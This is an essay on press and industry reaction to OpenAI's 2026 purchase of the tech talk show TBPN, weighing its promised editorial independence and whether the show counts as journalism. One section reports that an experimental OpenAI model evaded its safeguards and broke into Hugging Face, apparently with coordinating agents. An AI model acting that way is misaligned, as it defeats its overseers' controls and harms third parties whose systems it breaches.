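# Press and industry reaction to OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

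## What OpenAI bought and what it announced

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a live online talk show about technology and business. John Coogan and Jordi Hays, both former start-up founders, host the show every weekday for founders, investors and executives. They regularly discuss OpenAI on air, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has been their guest several times. Much of the reaction to the sale was about OpenAI owning a show that covers it. The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley's favourite tech talk show* (2026) noted that the deal was OpenAI's first purchase of a media company.

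### The show

Coogan and Hays started in October 2024 with a weekly podcast under the name Technology Brothers. They recorded it in a dark room at the Jonathan Club in downtown Los Angeles, the show's president, Dylan Abruscato, recalled in Television Academy's *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (2026). For something like the first 50 episodes they had no guests. Abruscato said that AI news moved so fast that a recorded episode felt stale by the time it went up, so the hosts went from one day a week to three, then to five, and then live. In March 2025 they took the name TBPN and began streaming for three hours each weekday, from 11am to 2pm Pacific time. (Some reports of the sale give March 2025 as the launch date. It is the date of the livestream.)

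The three-hour show follows a fairly fixed format. In the first hour, the hosts react to the day's news and to posts on X. The second usually includes one or two interviews with prominent guests, and the third consists of short conversations with people from young companies announcing a product or funding round. The hosts bang a large gong for funding rounds. In the summer of 2025, when AI companies were offering some researchers $100 million to change employer, the hosts covered the moves as a sports channel covers player transfers, with breaking-news alerts and trading cards. Abruscato counts this coverage among the main reasons people heard of the show. People usually compare the show to *SportsCenter*, the news programme of the American sports network ESPN.

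Neither host came from journalism. Coogan co-founded Soylent, which sells meal replacements, and later worked at the venture capital firm Founders Fund. Hays co-founded Party Round, a fundraising platform for start-ups, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*. The show's guests have included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Alex Karp of Palantir and the investor Mark Cuban. In Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), NPR's Shannon Bond described the interviews as friendly and techno-optimism as the show's defining trait.

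TBPN's audience is tiny by television standards. Katie Deighton of the *Wall Street Journal* put it at around 70,000 viewers per episode across all platforms, and the staff at 11, in a report that *OpenAI has acquired TBPN tech news show* (Roush, 2026) quoted at length. Abruscato repeated the audience figure in June. At the time of the sale, the show had about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube. It stood out because of who watched it. Deighton wrote that it had become popular with powerful people in Silicon Valley who think it supports their industry more than traditional news outlets do.

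### Revenue and price

TBPN relied on advertising for its income and sold it in an unusual way, which Coogan described in July in Newcomer Pod's *John Coogan on Selling TBPN to OpenAI, Sam Altman & the Future* (2026). Every sponsor signed for a year and appeared in every episode, with its logo on every clip, and the hosts were available off air to advise sponsors on marketing. The first big sponsor was the financial technology firm Ramp, whose commitment paid for equipment and staff when the show was new. Later sponsors included the New York Stock Exchange and Google's Gemini, a direct competitor of ChatGPT.

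The *Journal* reported TBPN's own revenue figures of around $5 million from advertising in 2025 and more than $30 million expected for 2026. TBPN also said it was profitable. The 2026 forecast had grown quickly. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* gave an earlier goal of $15 million, which TBPN had hired Abruscato to help it reach. When Eric Newcomer, the host of Newcomer Pod, asked about the $30 million, Coogan said it was "something around there".

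Neither side has confirmed what OpenAI paid. The *Financial Times* reported a price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and most later coverage repeats that phrase. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, declined to comment on the price when CNN's Gold and Stelter asked him about it for *OpenAI isn't just buying a podcast*. Television Academy gave a reported $100–125 million in June, and in July Newcomer suggested to Coogan that the figure was about $200 million. "We haven't commented," Coogan replied. "I don't think we ever will." Any figure more exact than the *Financial Times*'s is therefore hearsay. Even $100 million would be 20 times the show's 2025 revenue. Shontell (2026), in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, judged that the founders had timed their exit perfectly.

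The sum was small for OpenAI. Investors valued the whole company at $852 billion in a funding round it announced the same week, and a price of $200 million would be less than a four-thousandth of that. OpenAI was also preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company filed confidentially for one on 8 June 2026, without settling on a date for the offering.

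### Simo's memo

The main document of the deal is a memo to staff from Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, which OpenAI (2026) published on its website on 2 April. Simo led the purchase, and OpenAI made the first approach earlier in the year. According to Coogan, TBPN did not invite rival bids. He said the hosts were content with what they were doing and had told OpenAI that it would have to offer a price that made sense.

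Simo wrote that the "standard communications playbook" does not apply to OpenAI because it is not a typical company and is driving a very large technological shift. She argued that its mission therefore obliges it to make room for a "constructive conversation" about what AI is changing, centred on the people who build and use the technology. In her view, TBPN had already made such a space, so bringing the team in and helping it grow made more sense than building a copy.

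One sentence of this passage exists in two versions, though the difference doesn't affect the deal. On OpenAI's site, the mission is "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most kinds of work. When Coogan read the memo aloud that day, he said "the mission of bringing AGI to the world", and the Agence France-Presse story on CTV News has the same words.

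OpenAI promised that TBPN would continue to run its programming, choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions. Simo called this independence foundational to the show's credibility and wrote that the agreement explicitly protects it. OpenAI told the *Journal* that TBPN would also control its production schedule. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI, Supposedly Tightening Its Focus on Its Core Products, Buys Tech-Industry Talk* (2026) quoted that passage with open disbelief. Abruscato added branding to the list, and Lehane told CNN that the guarantees are in the contract. Simo did not quote the clause or name anyone who would settle a dispute over it. Coogan offered viewers a more practical assurance, saying that nobody can approve sentences in advance on a live show.

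In the memo, Simo also gave the TBPN team a second job. She admired their "comms and marketing instincts", noted that they had helped many brands market themselves online, and wanted to use their talent outside the show to help people understand what AI will mean for their daily lives. The hosts already did similar work for sponsors. Coogan described the arrangement that way in July, saying that after the show ends at 2pm, the team can talk to anyone at OpenAI about marketing, lately for its coding tool Codex and its products for large businesses. OpenAI had a gap in its communications leadership. Shontell noted that the post of chief communications officer had been vacant since Hannah Wong left earlier in the year, and Simo, who had been overseeing the communications department, announced a medical leave of several weeks the day after the deal.

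TBPN would sit in OpenAI's Strategy organisation and report to Lehane, a former strategist in the Clinton administration with a reputation for managing the press well. Lehane would therefore oversee the show and also call on its hosts for communications work.

Simo did not mention advertising in the memo. The *Journal* reported that TBPN would wind down its advertising business under OpenAI, giving up the source of nearly all the revenue described above. That plan did not last, and by July Coogan was saying that about ten advertisers had come back.

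In a statement OpenAI published below the memo, Hays wrote that the hosts had at times been critical of the industry, but that they were impressed by how open OpenAI's people were to feedback. He looked forward to "moving from commentary to real impact" in how the world receives the technology. Abruscato later gave a financial motive for the sale. TBPN had wanted to broadcast from Davos, tour colleges and hold its own conference, but it had about ten people, had never raised outside capital, and could not afford to.

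### Altman and Coogan

In a post on X about the deal, Altman called TBPN his favourite tech show. He wrote that he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI, and that he would do his part to help with "occasional stupid decisions". He was franker about the commercial side when he spoke to Axios the same day. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Calls TBPN Hosts 'Genius Marketers,' Vows Editorial Independence* reports that he called the hosts "genius marketers" and said AI needed better marketing.

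Altman and Coogan had known each other for years. Most accounts of their relationship draw on what Coogan said on the TBPN broadcast of 2 April. Altman invested in Coogan's first company, Soylent, in 2013, when Coogan was in his early twenties. When a later financing stalled, Coogan emailed Altman for help, and Altman resolved the problem in a five-minute phone call, on terms that Coogan remembers as favouring him over Altman. Altman was president of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains start-ups, when Coogan took his second company through it. The first deal Coogan saw in progress at Founders Fund was an investment in OpenAI, shortly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

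Altman was among the first people Coogan texted for an interview once TBPN began to grow, and he became the first head of an AI laboratory to appear on the show. His last visit before the sale was in February 2026. Coogan told viewers that this history was why the deal made sense to him, and on X he called it a "full circle moment". OpenAI's chief executive had also been one of Coogan's financial backers for more than a decade before the company bought the show, and Coogan disclosed this backing on the day.

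### The first week of coverage

Coverage was heavy for the purchase of an 11-person company. Deighton's report in the *Journal* supplied most of the figures that others used. The news agencies followed within hours. Reuters called the purchase a surprise in its headline, and Bloomberg contrasted it with OpenAI's earlier purchases, which were made mainly to recruit AI talent. Mediagazer, a media news aggregator, listed more than 30 outlets and individual accounts discussing the *Journal*'s story, including CNBC, *Forbes* and the personal feeds of technology reporters. The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that some OpenAI employees had thought the announcement was a late April Fools' joke. CNN, *Fortune* and NPR published longer pieces over the following days.

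Most of these writers asked whether the promise of independence could hold under Lehane. Axios also asked whether executives of rival companies would still agree to be interviewed on a show that OpenAI owns. TheWrap's weekly column *The Media Front* discussed whether Coogan and Hays had ever been doing journalism, and remarked on the timing, since OpenAI was then planning its IPO for late 2026. Several writers wondered what OpenAI stood to gain from owning a programme already favourable to it. Weeks before the purchase, OpenAI's executives had told staff to cut back on "side quests", meaning projects outside the core products, and the company had shut down its video app Sora. CNN asked Lehane whether a talk show was another side quest. He answered that the company's focus was on where it spends its computing power, and that TBPN had nothing to do with that.

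## Whether the show could stay editorially independent

OpenAI promised that TBPN would keep its editorial independence, and much of the early criticism came from people who did not believe it. Some of the disagreement was about OpenAI and Lehane, and some arose because writers differed on how much freedom "editorial independence" meant.

In the narrow sense, a programme has editorial independence when its makers choose the subjects, guests and opinions without direction from the owner. Besides permission to book guests, they need freedom from the owner's instructions, including informal ones such as an executive's call suggesting that a story could wait until Monday. They also need some security about money and jobs, because an owner who controls the budget and staffing can influence the show without discussing its content. And they should have no other duties to the owner, since people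 who also promote a company have a reason to protect it on air. Roughly speaking, OpenAI granted some of these freedoms and withheld others.

### What OpenAI promised

The promise is firmest on the choice of guests and subjects. Nearly everything that OpenAI and Abruscato listed in April (programming, guests, editorial decisions, production schedule, branding) concerns what goes on air and how it looks. The promise also implies that OpenAI executives may not overrule the hosts' editorial decisions. But OpenAI's announcement contains no rule against executives making suggestions, and no procedure for a host who feels pressured. The live format rules out the crudest kind of control, as Coogan said, but it offers less protection against omissions, because the hosts can drop a subject before the broadcast starts.

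OpenAI's announcement offers no assurance about money or jobs. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* objected mainly that OpenAI pays the salaries, sets the structure and can replace staff. The April plan to close the advertising business made the problem worse. Before the sale, TBPN could probably have lost any one of its sponsors and carried on, but under the plan OpenAI would supply all of its money. Some advertisers later returned, but this protects the hosts less than it might seem to, because OpenAI owns the company the advertisers pay.

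A commentary in Fortune (2026) on 11 April was more sympathetic to such deals. It argued that people assume the worst when a technology company buys a media company, without asking whether the buyer has the resources to invest and a business model committed to preserving editorial quality. Those seem like the right questions. In April, OpenAI had plenty of resources but was planning to shut down TBPN's business model.

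Simo's memo promised the hosts editorial independence but also gave them marketing work for OpenAI. OpenAI would have to take that work away to resolve the conflict, because rewording the promise would not be enough.

The Decoder concluded that OpenAI's promises contradict each other, because an outlet that reports to a company's communications department "isn't independent", however much freedom it starts with. That is right if independence includes security of jobs and budget, but not if it only means that Coogan and Hays pick their own guests. Under the narrower definition, OpenAI could fully keep its promises and still have most of the influence that worries the critics.

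### The case against

The sceptics' argument starts from facts that OpenAI itself announced:

- TBPN regularly covers OpenAI.
- Its staff report to Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political work.
- The same staff help with OpenAI's marketing.

The sceptics conclude from these three facts that viewers cannot rely on the show to treat OpenAI like any other company. All three matter. A show that didn't cover OpenAI, such as a cooking programme, could report to Lehane without much harm. If TBPN covered OpenAI but answered to an outside trustee, the hosts could criticise the company without worrying about their jobs. If they did no marketing, they would still have a conflict of interest, but the show would be their only job.

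The critics' conclusion also depends on a premise that most of them left unstated, that people tend to go easy on whoever controls their employment. That tendency is hard to deny, but it has exceptions, since newspapers do sometimes embarrass their owners. Newspapers that do this usually have an editor between their reporters and the owner's other interests, and OpenAI named nobody to fill that role between the hosts and Lehane.

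Transformer, a publication about AI and its politics, covered the purchase in *AI populism's safety problem*, its weekly briefing of 3 April. The purchase came first in the briefing's "need to know" list, but the item itself was only a few lines long. Transformer wrote that the reporting line to Lehane and the marketing work raised questions about the claim that the show would stay independent, but it did not try to answer them. It also passed on a report by The Information that Simo had bought TBPN to fix OpenAI's communications after recent missteps. If that is correct, the marketing work was close to being the reason for the purchase, and OpenAI is unlikely to drop it quietly.

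Much of the doubt concerned Lehane himself. A second piece in Fortune (2026), from 7 April, described the deal as probably the least important of that week's OpenAI news, but it too named Lehane as a reason many people were sceptical of the promise.

Lehane made his name in the Clinton White House, according to Lapowsky's profile for Transformer, *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, which draws on interviews with 18 sources. There he coined the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" and worked to discredit the president's investigators. He later helped Airbnb fight local housing regulation and set up Fairshake, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend without limit on campaigns) that the cryptocurrency industry used to target hostile candidates in the 2024 elections. Lehane advised Altman as a consultant when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, joined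 the company in early 2024 and took charge of global policy that August. He also co-wrote a film called *Knife Fight* and a book on damage control whose ten commandments include "Respond with Overwhelming Force". In a talk at Amherst College, he argued that people who attack you should have to pay "some type of price", at least by having their motives and backers exposed.

None of this is evidence that Lehane has ever told a programme what to broadcast. A friend and former colleague told Lapowsky that Lehane has to believe in a fight before he takes it on, and OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said he aims to make AI's disruption benefit people. Still, OpenAI could have put the show under almost anyone else if it had mainly wanted to reassure viewers.

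Om Malik, a San Francisco writer and investor who used to work in media, drew a stronger conclusion from the same reporting line. The Decoder had described Lehane as head of communications, which is not quite his job. *Why OpenAI bought TBPN* treats the difference as revealing, because OpenAI had placed the show under strategy instead of communications. "You don't put an editorially independent media property under your political operative," Malik wrote. He inferred that OpenAI saw TBPN as part of its overall strategy, with independence as the way to sell it. His inference is reasonable, but companies also choose odd reporting lines for mundane reasons, and OpenAI had no chief communications officer at the time for the show to report to.

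Malik's supporting points are weaker. He mocked a press release that he said mentioned editorial independence four times, and the invention of the phrase "Editorial Independence Covenant". He gave no source for either point, and the announcement on OpenAI's site uses "editorial independence" once and never uses "covenant". He also compared TBPN to *Pravda*, the official newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party, which he called technically independent too. This is best read as a joke.

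The nearest thing to a precedent inside OpenAI involves its economists. Lapowsky cites a December 2025 *Wired* report that at least two researchers had left the company. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in his farewell message that OpenAI was stifling its economic research team and that the team was turning into an advocacy arm. The parallel with TBPN is fairly close, because OpenAI employed these people to reach their own conclusions on a subject where it badly wanted particular ones. Bourgeois declined to discuss individual departures but defended the team's "rigorous analysis". She also credited Lehane with pushing to hire Aaron Chatterji, a former chief economist of the US Commerce Department, as OpenAI's chief economist.

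It is much less clear how far Lehane was responsible for what the researchers complained about. The Chatterji hire suggests that he had some say in who did economics at OpenAI, and a former employee told Lapowsky that Lehane's growing influence contributed to some safety-focused colleagues' decisions to leave. The evidence comes from one farewell message and one anonymous source, and OpenAI flatly disagrees. It should make TBPN viewers somewhat more worried, but it is not conclusive.

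A similar dispute arose two months after the TBPN deal, over a super PAC called Leading the Future. Lehane had advised on its creation, and he told *Wired* that he now wanted to let the group be "their own independent outside thing". But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported in June that the head of an affiliated group had listed OpenAI among his funders and said that the corporate funders "all have a say". Both OpenAI and the super PAC denied that OpenAI had ever given it money, and OpenAI denied directing it. Either way, Lehane was vouching for the independence of a second organisation whose own people had described it differently. The same article reported that OpenAI employees had pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May and that the company published a clarification shortly afterwards, so pressure from colleagues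 can have some effect on his department.

### The *Washington Post* and CBS News

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, wrote sarcastically that he was sure TBPN would be as independent as the *Washington Post* under Jeff Bezos and CBS News under David Ellison. He added in the same tone that many publications have stayed independent "while reporting to the head of PR for a company they ostensibly cover".

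Gruber did not explain the comparisons. Bezos, the founder of Amazon, announced in February 2025 that the *Post*'s opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets. Ellison, who runs CBS's parent company Paramount, made Bari Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News. The day after the TBPN deal, CNN's media newsletter reported talk that Weiss would overhaul *60 Minutes*, the network's best-known news programme, and might put an outsider in charge of it for the first time. Neither owner had to dictate a story to make these changes. An owner who controls appointments can do a lot to shape coverage without breaking a promise about guests and subjects, which is mostly what OpenAI's promise to TBPN covered.

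Ellison has since made his own promise about CNN, whose parent company, Warner Bros., merged with Paramount in October 2026. *David Ellison Tells Anderson Cooper He’ll Protect CNN’s Editorial Independence* (Boniello, 2026) reports that he told the CNN presenter at a town hall that he would protect the network's independence and avoid layoffs. It makes sense to give these assurances together, because journalists who expect layoffs have good reason to wonder whether their coverage could get them laid off.

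The comparison with the *Post* and CBS makes TBPN look better in one respect, because AI is TBPN's daily subject, whereas their owners' businesses take up only a small part of their general coverage. But it is also unfair to TBPN, because both had long records of investigating powerful people that a new owner could damage, and several critics doubted that TBPN had such a record. Brown observed in *TBPN’s Lovable Underdog Era Ends* that some critics questioned the very idea that two industry enthusiasts needed editorial independence, which is an argument about what kind of programme TBPN was.

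### Lehane's defence

Lehane answered the critics in Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026). "We do have an editorial independence commitment that's built into the agreement," he said, and he cited the resurgence of X under Elon Musk as an example of what happens when a big company owns a media property. He also argued that independence served OpenAI's own interest, because the more independent an alternative place for conversations about AI is, and the more people recognise it as independent, "the more effective it's going to be". He described OpenAI's role as supplying the resources for the show to reach many more people.

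A clause in a contract is worth something. If OpenAI broke it, Coogan and Hays would at least have a document to wave. But they would have to wave it at their employer, and viewers, who have not seen the text, have no way of enforcing it. (Coogan discussed what the clause means in practice with Newcomer in July.)

Musk may well have gained from owning X, though Semafor called even that debatable, but X is an odd example because few people would describe it as independent of him. Lehane's other comparisons have the same problem. He told Gold and Stelter that the deal was like news outlets hosting sponsored content, or sports teams having dedicated channels. But the sponsor decides what goes into sponsored content, and nobody expects a team's own channel to criticize the team harshly.

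The argument from self-interest is better, because it does not depend on trusting Lehane. A show that everybody took for an advertisement would be of little use to OpenAI. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, told NPR's Shannon Bond, in a report republished by Michigan Public, that audiences may take an outlet less seriously once they see it as a company organ. Altman seems to have understood this. On the day of the deal, he said his only worry was whether the world would still trust the hosts to be harsh on OpenAI, according to TheWrap. So OpenAI has a reason to tolerate criticism, and probably to welcome some of it, because a host's complaint about a clumsy product launch does the company little harm and makes his next compliment more believable.

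However, an incentive like this supports only as much independence as is profitable for the owner. If a serious story, such as one about hidden losses on the eve of the IPO or a grave safety failure, took 0.1% off OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, its investors would lose $852 million, several times the reported price of the show. If silence on TBPN could prevent that loss, a purely self-interested owner would sacrifice the show's credibility.

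Lehane told Gold and Stelter that TBPN is not about "scooping or breaking news". A scandal at OpenAI would almost certainly come out in a newspaper or a court filing, and most of TBPN's well-informed viewers would know of it before the show began. Ignoring it would embarrass OpenAI and usually wouldn't keep the story quiet. The incentive Lehane described therefore holds up fairly well for whether the hosts mention stories that are already public. It is weaker for how long they spend on the subject, whom they invite to discuss it and how hard they press, because viewers have more trouble judging those things.

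The incentive fails for things the public does not know. The hosts' marketing work takes them inside OpenAI, where they may hear about delays, quarrels or safety problems before any reporter does. An independent journalist would try to publish such news. If Coogan and Hays keep quiet, they lose no credibility, because viewers can't tell that anything was left out. Lehane and Altman both talked about whether people would see the show as independent, but a show that withheld such news could look entirely independent without being so.

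### A damaging story: the Hugging Face hack

The show's independence was tested within four months, when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its experimental models had evaded its safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a widely used online library of open AI models and data. Lawmakers from both parties called for investigations and legal action. On TBPN, Hays said that "anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem". In Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents*, Kyle Paoletta cites the remark as an example of industry insiders treating the attack as good for business. He also finds that the show's analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation, and thinks this is hardly surprising given who owns the show.

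So the hosts did not ignore the story, which is what the argument above would predict. Hays's remark is what one would expect from a programme that OpenAI owns, but one would have expected the same from TBPN before the sale, so we can learn little from it about the sale's effect. Paoletta's article also quotes Dwarkesh Patel, whose popular technology podcast does not belong to OpenAI. Patel was less interested in the legal questions than in how the AI agents had coordinated, which he likened to Philip of Macedon assembling his army. If a podcaster outside the company was that calm about the hack, ownership is not needed to explain why Hays was. Hays's remark is also only one sentence from a show that runs for 15 hours a week.

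### Funding compared with ownership

Transformer, which raised the doubts on 3 April, also depends on outside funding. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) describes it as a project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that also pays for early-career reporters to work in newsrooms. Most of its funding comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. This is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and it has ties to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to Tani's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025). Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* (2026) also lists the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI, among Tarbell's backers. If money from interested parties rules out independence, the objection to TBPN applies to Transformer too.

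TBPN and Transformer make very similar promises about choosing their own stories and taking no instructions. Transformer promises that its funders have no part in selecting stories and do not review or influence them. Its readers mostly have to take this on trust, as TBPN's viewers do. Transformer's funding is also insecure, because its main funder could decline to renew its support and it takes no advertising.

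The differences are in who pays and what else the staff do. Coefficient Giving does not make chatbots, so an embarrassing story about ChatGPT would not harm it. Transformer's policy does not give its staff a second job promoting the foundation, and they may not own shares in the companies they cover. They must also disclose the relationship when they report on a funder. For example, Lapowsky's profile of Lehane mentions the Future of Life Institute and includes a note in brackets that the institute has given money to Transformer's publisher.

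The potential bias also differs. Coefficient Giving's money may affect which subjects Transformer treats as important, and Transformer openly says it covers AI in the belief that the technology might pose risks to society as a whole. Readers can allow for a general outlook like that fairly easily. OpenAI's ownership gives TBPN a reason to treat OpenAI differently from its competitors, which viewers would have to catch case by case.

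Axios is a closer comparison because it gets money from OpenAI itself. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) reported that OpenAI was paying for four new local newsrooms for three years. Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, called the sum "significant" but said that nothing Axios does depends on OpenAI. Axios covers OpenAI constantly and has interviewed Altman more than once. A disclosure below one of those interviews, Axios's *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), describes the arrangement, under which OpenAI also gets access to part of Axios's archive and provides some AI tools. The disclosure ends by stating that Axios has editorial independence.

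The claim of editorial independence is easier to believe for Axios than for TBPN. OpenAI cannot dismiss an Axios reporter, and the deal does not require Axios's staff to market Codex. If OpenAI lets the deal lapse after three years, Axios will have to find other funding for four local newsrooms, whereas OpenAI can close TBPN if it loses interest in the show.

OpenAI has itself objected to much weaker ties than these. In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that the company had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. Tani found that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, but did not dispute the reporting. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and Tarbell's funders included the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC added a disclosure. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre never directs coverage and that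 OpenAI was trying to discredit reporting whose findings it had not addressed. Tani had some sympathy with the complaint, and advised editors to think twice before taking in journalists paid by an outside group with an ideological point of view.

OpenAI reasonably wanted readers to know about the reporter's connection to a group in the story. But that connection ran through a non-profit with many other donors, and the reporter's editors worked for NBC. TBPN's connection to OpenAI is more direct, because OpenAI employs the hosts. TBPN is a daily technology show and OpenAI comes up most days, so by the standard that OpenAI applied to NBC, it owes its viewers a disclosure each time.

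## Whether a company-owned talk show counts as journalism

Some critics thought OpenAI's promise of editorial independence was irrelevant because TBPN had never done journalism. Others accused OpenAI of passing off publicity as journalism. The coverage often treated several different activities as one, which makes these complaints harder to judge.

Reporters find information the public does not have and check it, usually by asking the people concerned for their side. Commentators explain or judge facts that others have established. Interviewers may press their guests or be friendly and let them talk. Corporate publicity is defined by its purpose, which is to improve people's opinion of the company that pays for it. A programme made up entirely of commentary and friendly interviews can therefore also be publicity.

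### What the hosts do

TBPN does almost no reporting, and its hosts acknowledge this. "We were never in the scoop industry," Coogan said on the day of the sale, as quoted by TheWrap. Hays said that when companies offered them an exclusive, they would suggest taking it to the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* or Bloomberg. Coogan wanted the company to come on the show afterwards and discuss the strategy behind the news. Reporters compete fiercely for exclusives, so hosts who turn them down are fairly clearly not working as reporters.

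In October 2025, the hosts told Mike Isaac of the *New York Times* that they don't consider themselves journalists and happily call themselves "tech-positive", according to an account of his profile in Defector's *Tech Media Propaganda Operation Makes It Official, Goes In-House At OpenAI*. In the statement OpenAI published with the deal, Hays described the show's work until then as "commentary". That fits the first hour of the programme, and most of the rest is friendly interviews.

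A story that Hays told the *New Yorker*, which TheWrap repeated, illustrates how friendly the show is to its guests. Guests had come on and described their product as a big opportunity because it displaced labour. Hays found it hilarious that they said so out loud, and he advised them to "say it better" and present a more attractive vision of the technology. Relaxed guests evidently say revealing things, so an easy interview can still inform viewers. But a reporter would have wanted to know which jobs and how many, while Hays, at least as he told the story, was thinking like a publicist about how the guests could have phrased it.

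None of this quite settles whether TBPN is journalism. Most people would call newspaper columnists journalists, even those who never break a story. But readers expect a columnist to have no financial stake in the subject, or to disclose one.

### The "No Joke" argument

On the evening of the deal, Martin Peers of The Information wrote a newsletter titled "Why OpenAI's TBPN Deal is No Joke". He opened by joking that, after closing its video app Sora, OpenAI had gone from using AI to generate videos to using videos to drive AI adoption. He described the show's interviews as "schmoozy".

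Gold and Stelter quoted the core of Peers's argument the next day. He called the promise of independence irrelevant and asked, "Independence for what purpose?" Journalists need independence so that they can publish things their owner would dislike. He thought TBPN would never have done a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI anyway, so the promise protects nothing. He thought it was fine for people in technology to have somewhere to talk to each other, and did not mean his argument as an insult.

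Defector made the same argument much more rudely. It asked what good independence is to a "hype man" and compared the hosts' relationship with the technology industry to Vince Shlomi's with the Slap Chop, a kitchen gadget he sold in television advertisements. The article also called Coogan and Hays knowledgeable, personable and funny. It said that famous guests came on the show because they could count on friendly treatment, and that Mark Zuckerberg, who avoids most of the press, appeared because nobody would ask him anything hard. PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions* concluded that a show that attracts guests by guaranteeing friendliness has little capacity for confrontation to lose.

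Peers is right about investigations, but his argument fails for commentators' judgements. A film critic doesn't investigate studios, yet her readers would still want to know if a studio paid her salary. TBPN's hosts talk every day about which AI models are good, which companies are doing well and which funding rounds make sense. Even if they have never done investigative reporting, they could badly mislead viewers about how OpenAI's coding tool compares with a rival's.

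Defector could reply that the hosts' judgements were always favourable, but before the sale they were favourable to more or less everyone. A show that is equally nice to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is at least fair between them, and viewers could learn something by noticing when the hosts were less enthusiastic than usual. Independence protected that fairness. A newspaper has more to protect, but the fairness still matters to an audience of investors and founders who choose between these companies.

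Hays once seemed to think that taking outside money could harm the show. In 2025, Abram Brown of The Information asked him whether he and Coogan planned to take money from investors. Hays said they could raise perhaps $15 million within an hour, but that he believed it "would destroy us". He later sold the whole company for much more than that, though his concern in 2025 may have been pressure to grow rather than pressure on the show's opinions.

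Peers's employer, The Information, competes with TBPN. By October 2025 it was running a daily live show, TITV, which began at 10am Pacific time, an hour before TBPN. In its blurb for *TITV Special Edition* (2025), The Information promises news from the people who break the story and adds, "The rest is just commentary." It has a commercial reason to emphasize the difference between reporting and commentary, but the difference is real, and Coogan makes the same distinction.

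### If viewers take the show for news

The Decoder, a news site about AI, took nearly the opposite view from Peers and called the deal "lobbying dressed up as journalism". It said OpenAI had bought a group of influencers who deliver their coverage in the bland style of American news channels. It compared the show to the podcasts of Joe Rogan and Lex Fridman, where technology leaders can present theories about the future of humanity that often serve their own companies, with little pushback.

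The Decoder argued that OpenAI must have bought TBPN to influence public opinion, probably about AI in general more than about OpenAI. It reasoned that OpenAI was not after the advertising income, and could have sponsored TBPN or started a similar programme if it had only wanted a constructive conversation about AI. This is plausible but not conclusive, since OpenAI also wanted the hosts for marketing work, and sponsors do not usually get to hire the presenters. The Decoder itself allowed that the deal might just be a favour between old friends.

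"Lobbying" is a slightly odd word for a show whose small audience mostly works in or around technology. Defector also noted that the public OpenAI needs to win over is worried about jobs and electricity bills, while the show's audience mostly doesn't share those worries. TBPN would need a much larger audience, or its clips would have to spread widely, before it could do what The Decoder feared.

Whether anybody presented the show as journalism is less clear. The hosts tell interviewers that they aren't journalists, but the programme looks like a news channel, with breaking-news graphics and a name that alludes to ESPN. Hays's statement in April also mentioned "covering the daily news". Field's report for The Verge, *OpenAI just bought TBPN*, named Bloomberg, CNBC and Fox Business as the show's competitors, all of which employ reporters. In May OpenAI posted *On the air with AI* (2026), a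 session about the making of the show, on its training site. One speaker was Evan Hirsch, a former NBC News producer who helps run OpenAI's efforts to get newsrooms to adopt its tools. OpenAI was evidently comfortable with offering TBPN to journalists as an example, though newsrooms can learn production techniques from a talk show.

Regular viewers are unlikely to mistake TBPN for news, because they know the hosts and almost certainly know about the sale, but someone who sees a two-minute clip on X might. If the clip shows a chief executive promising that a product will cure diseases by next year, and nobody objects, a viewer who thinks the hosts are journalists will probably assume that somebody checked the claim and trust it more than he should. A clear label would mostly prevent this harm, which can happen with any friendly show, whoever owns it.

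TBPN could also weaken reporting, even if it fools no one. The show gets most of its facts from newspapers, as the hosts acknowledged when they told a *Times* reporter, "We can't do what we do without you guys." Brown wrote that they had won access to people who would never speak as readily to a reporter. An executive who can reach investors and recruits through a pleasant hour with Coogan and Hays has less reason to sit for a difficult interview with the *Journal*. If enough executives choose the show, reporters will find out less, and eventually commentators will have less to discuss. This seems to be a more serious worry than viewers being fooled, and it applied to TBPN long before OpenAI bought it.

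### Going direct

"Going direct" is a term used by executives who avoid reporters. It means that a company announces and explains its own news without relying on independent journalists. Oreskovic (2026), in *With an IPO on the horizon, OpenAI needs to own the narrative*, interpreted the TBPN deal as an example of this. He wrote that some prominent venture capitalists and start-ups had recommended the practice for a few years, and that Altman seemed to be following their advice. He argued that the quickest way to control a narrative is to own the medium that distributes it.

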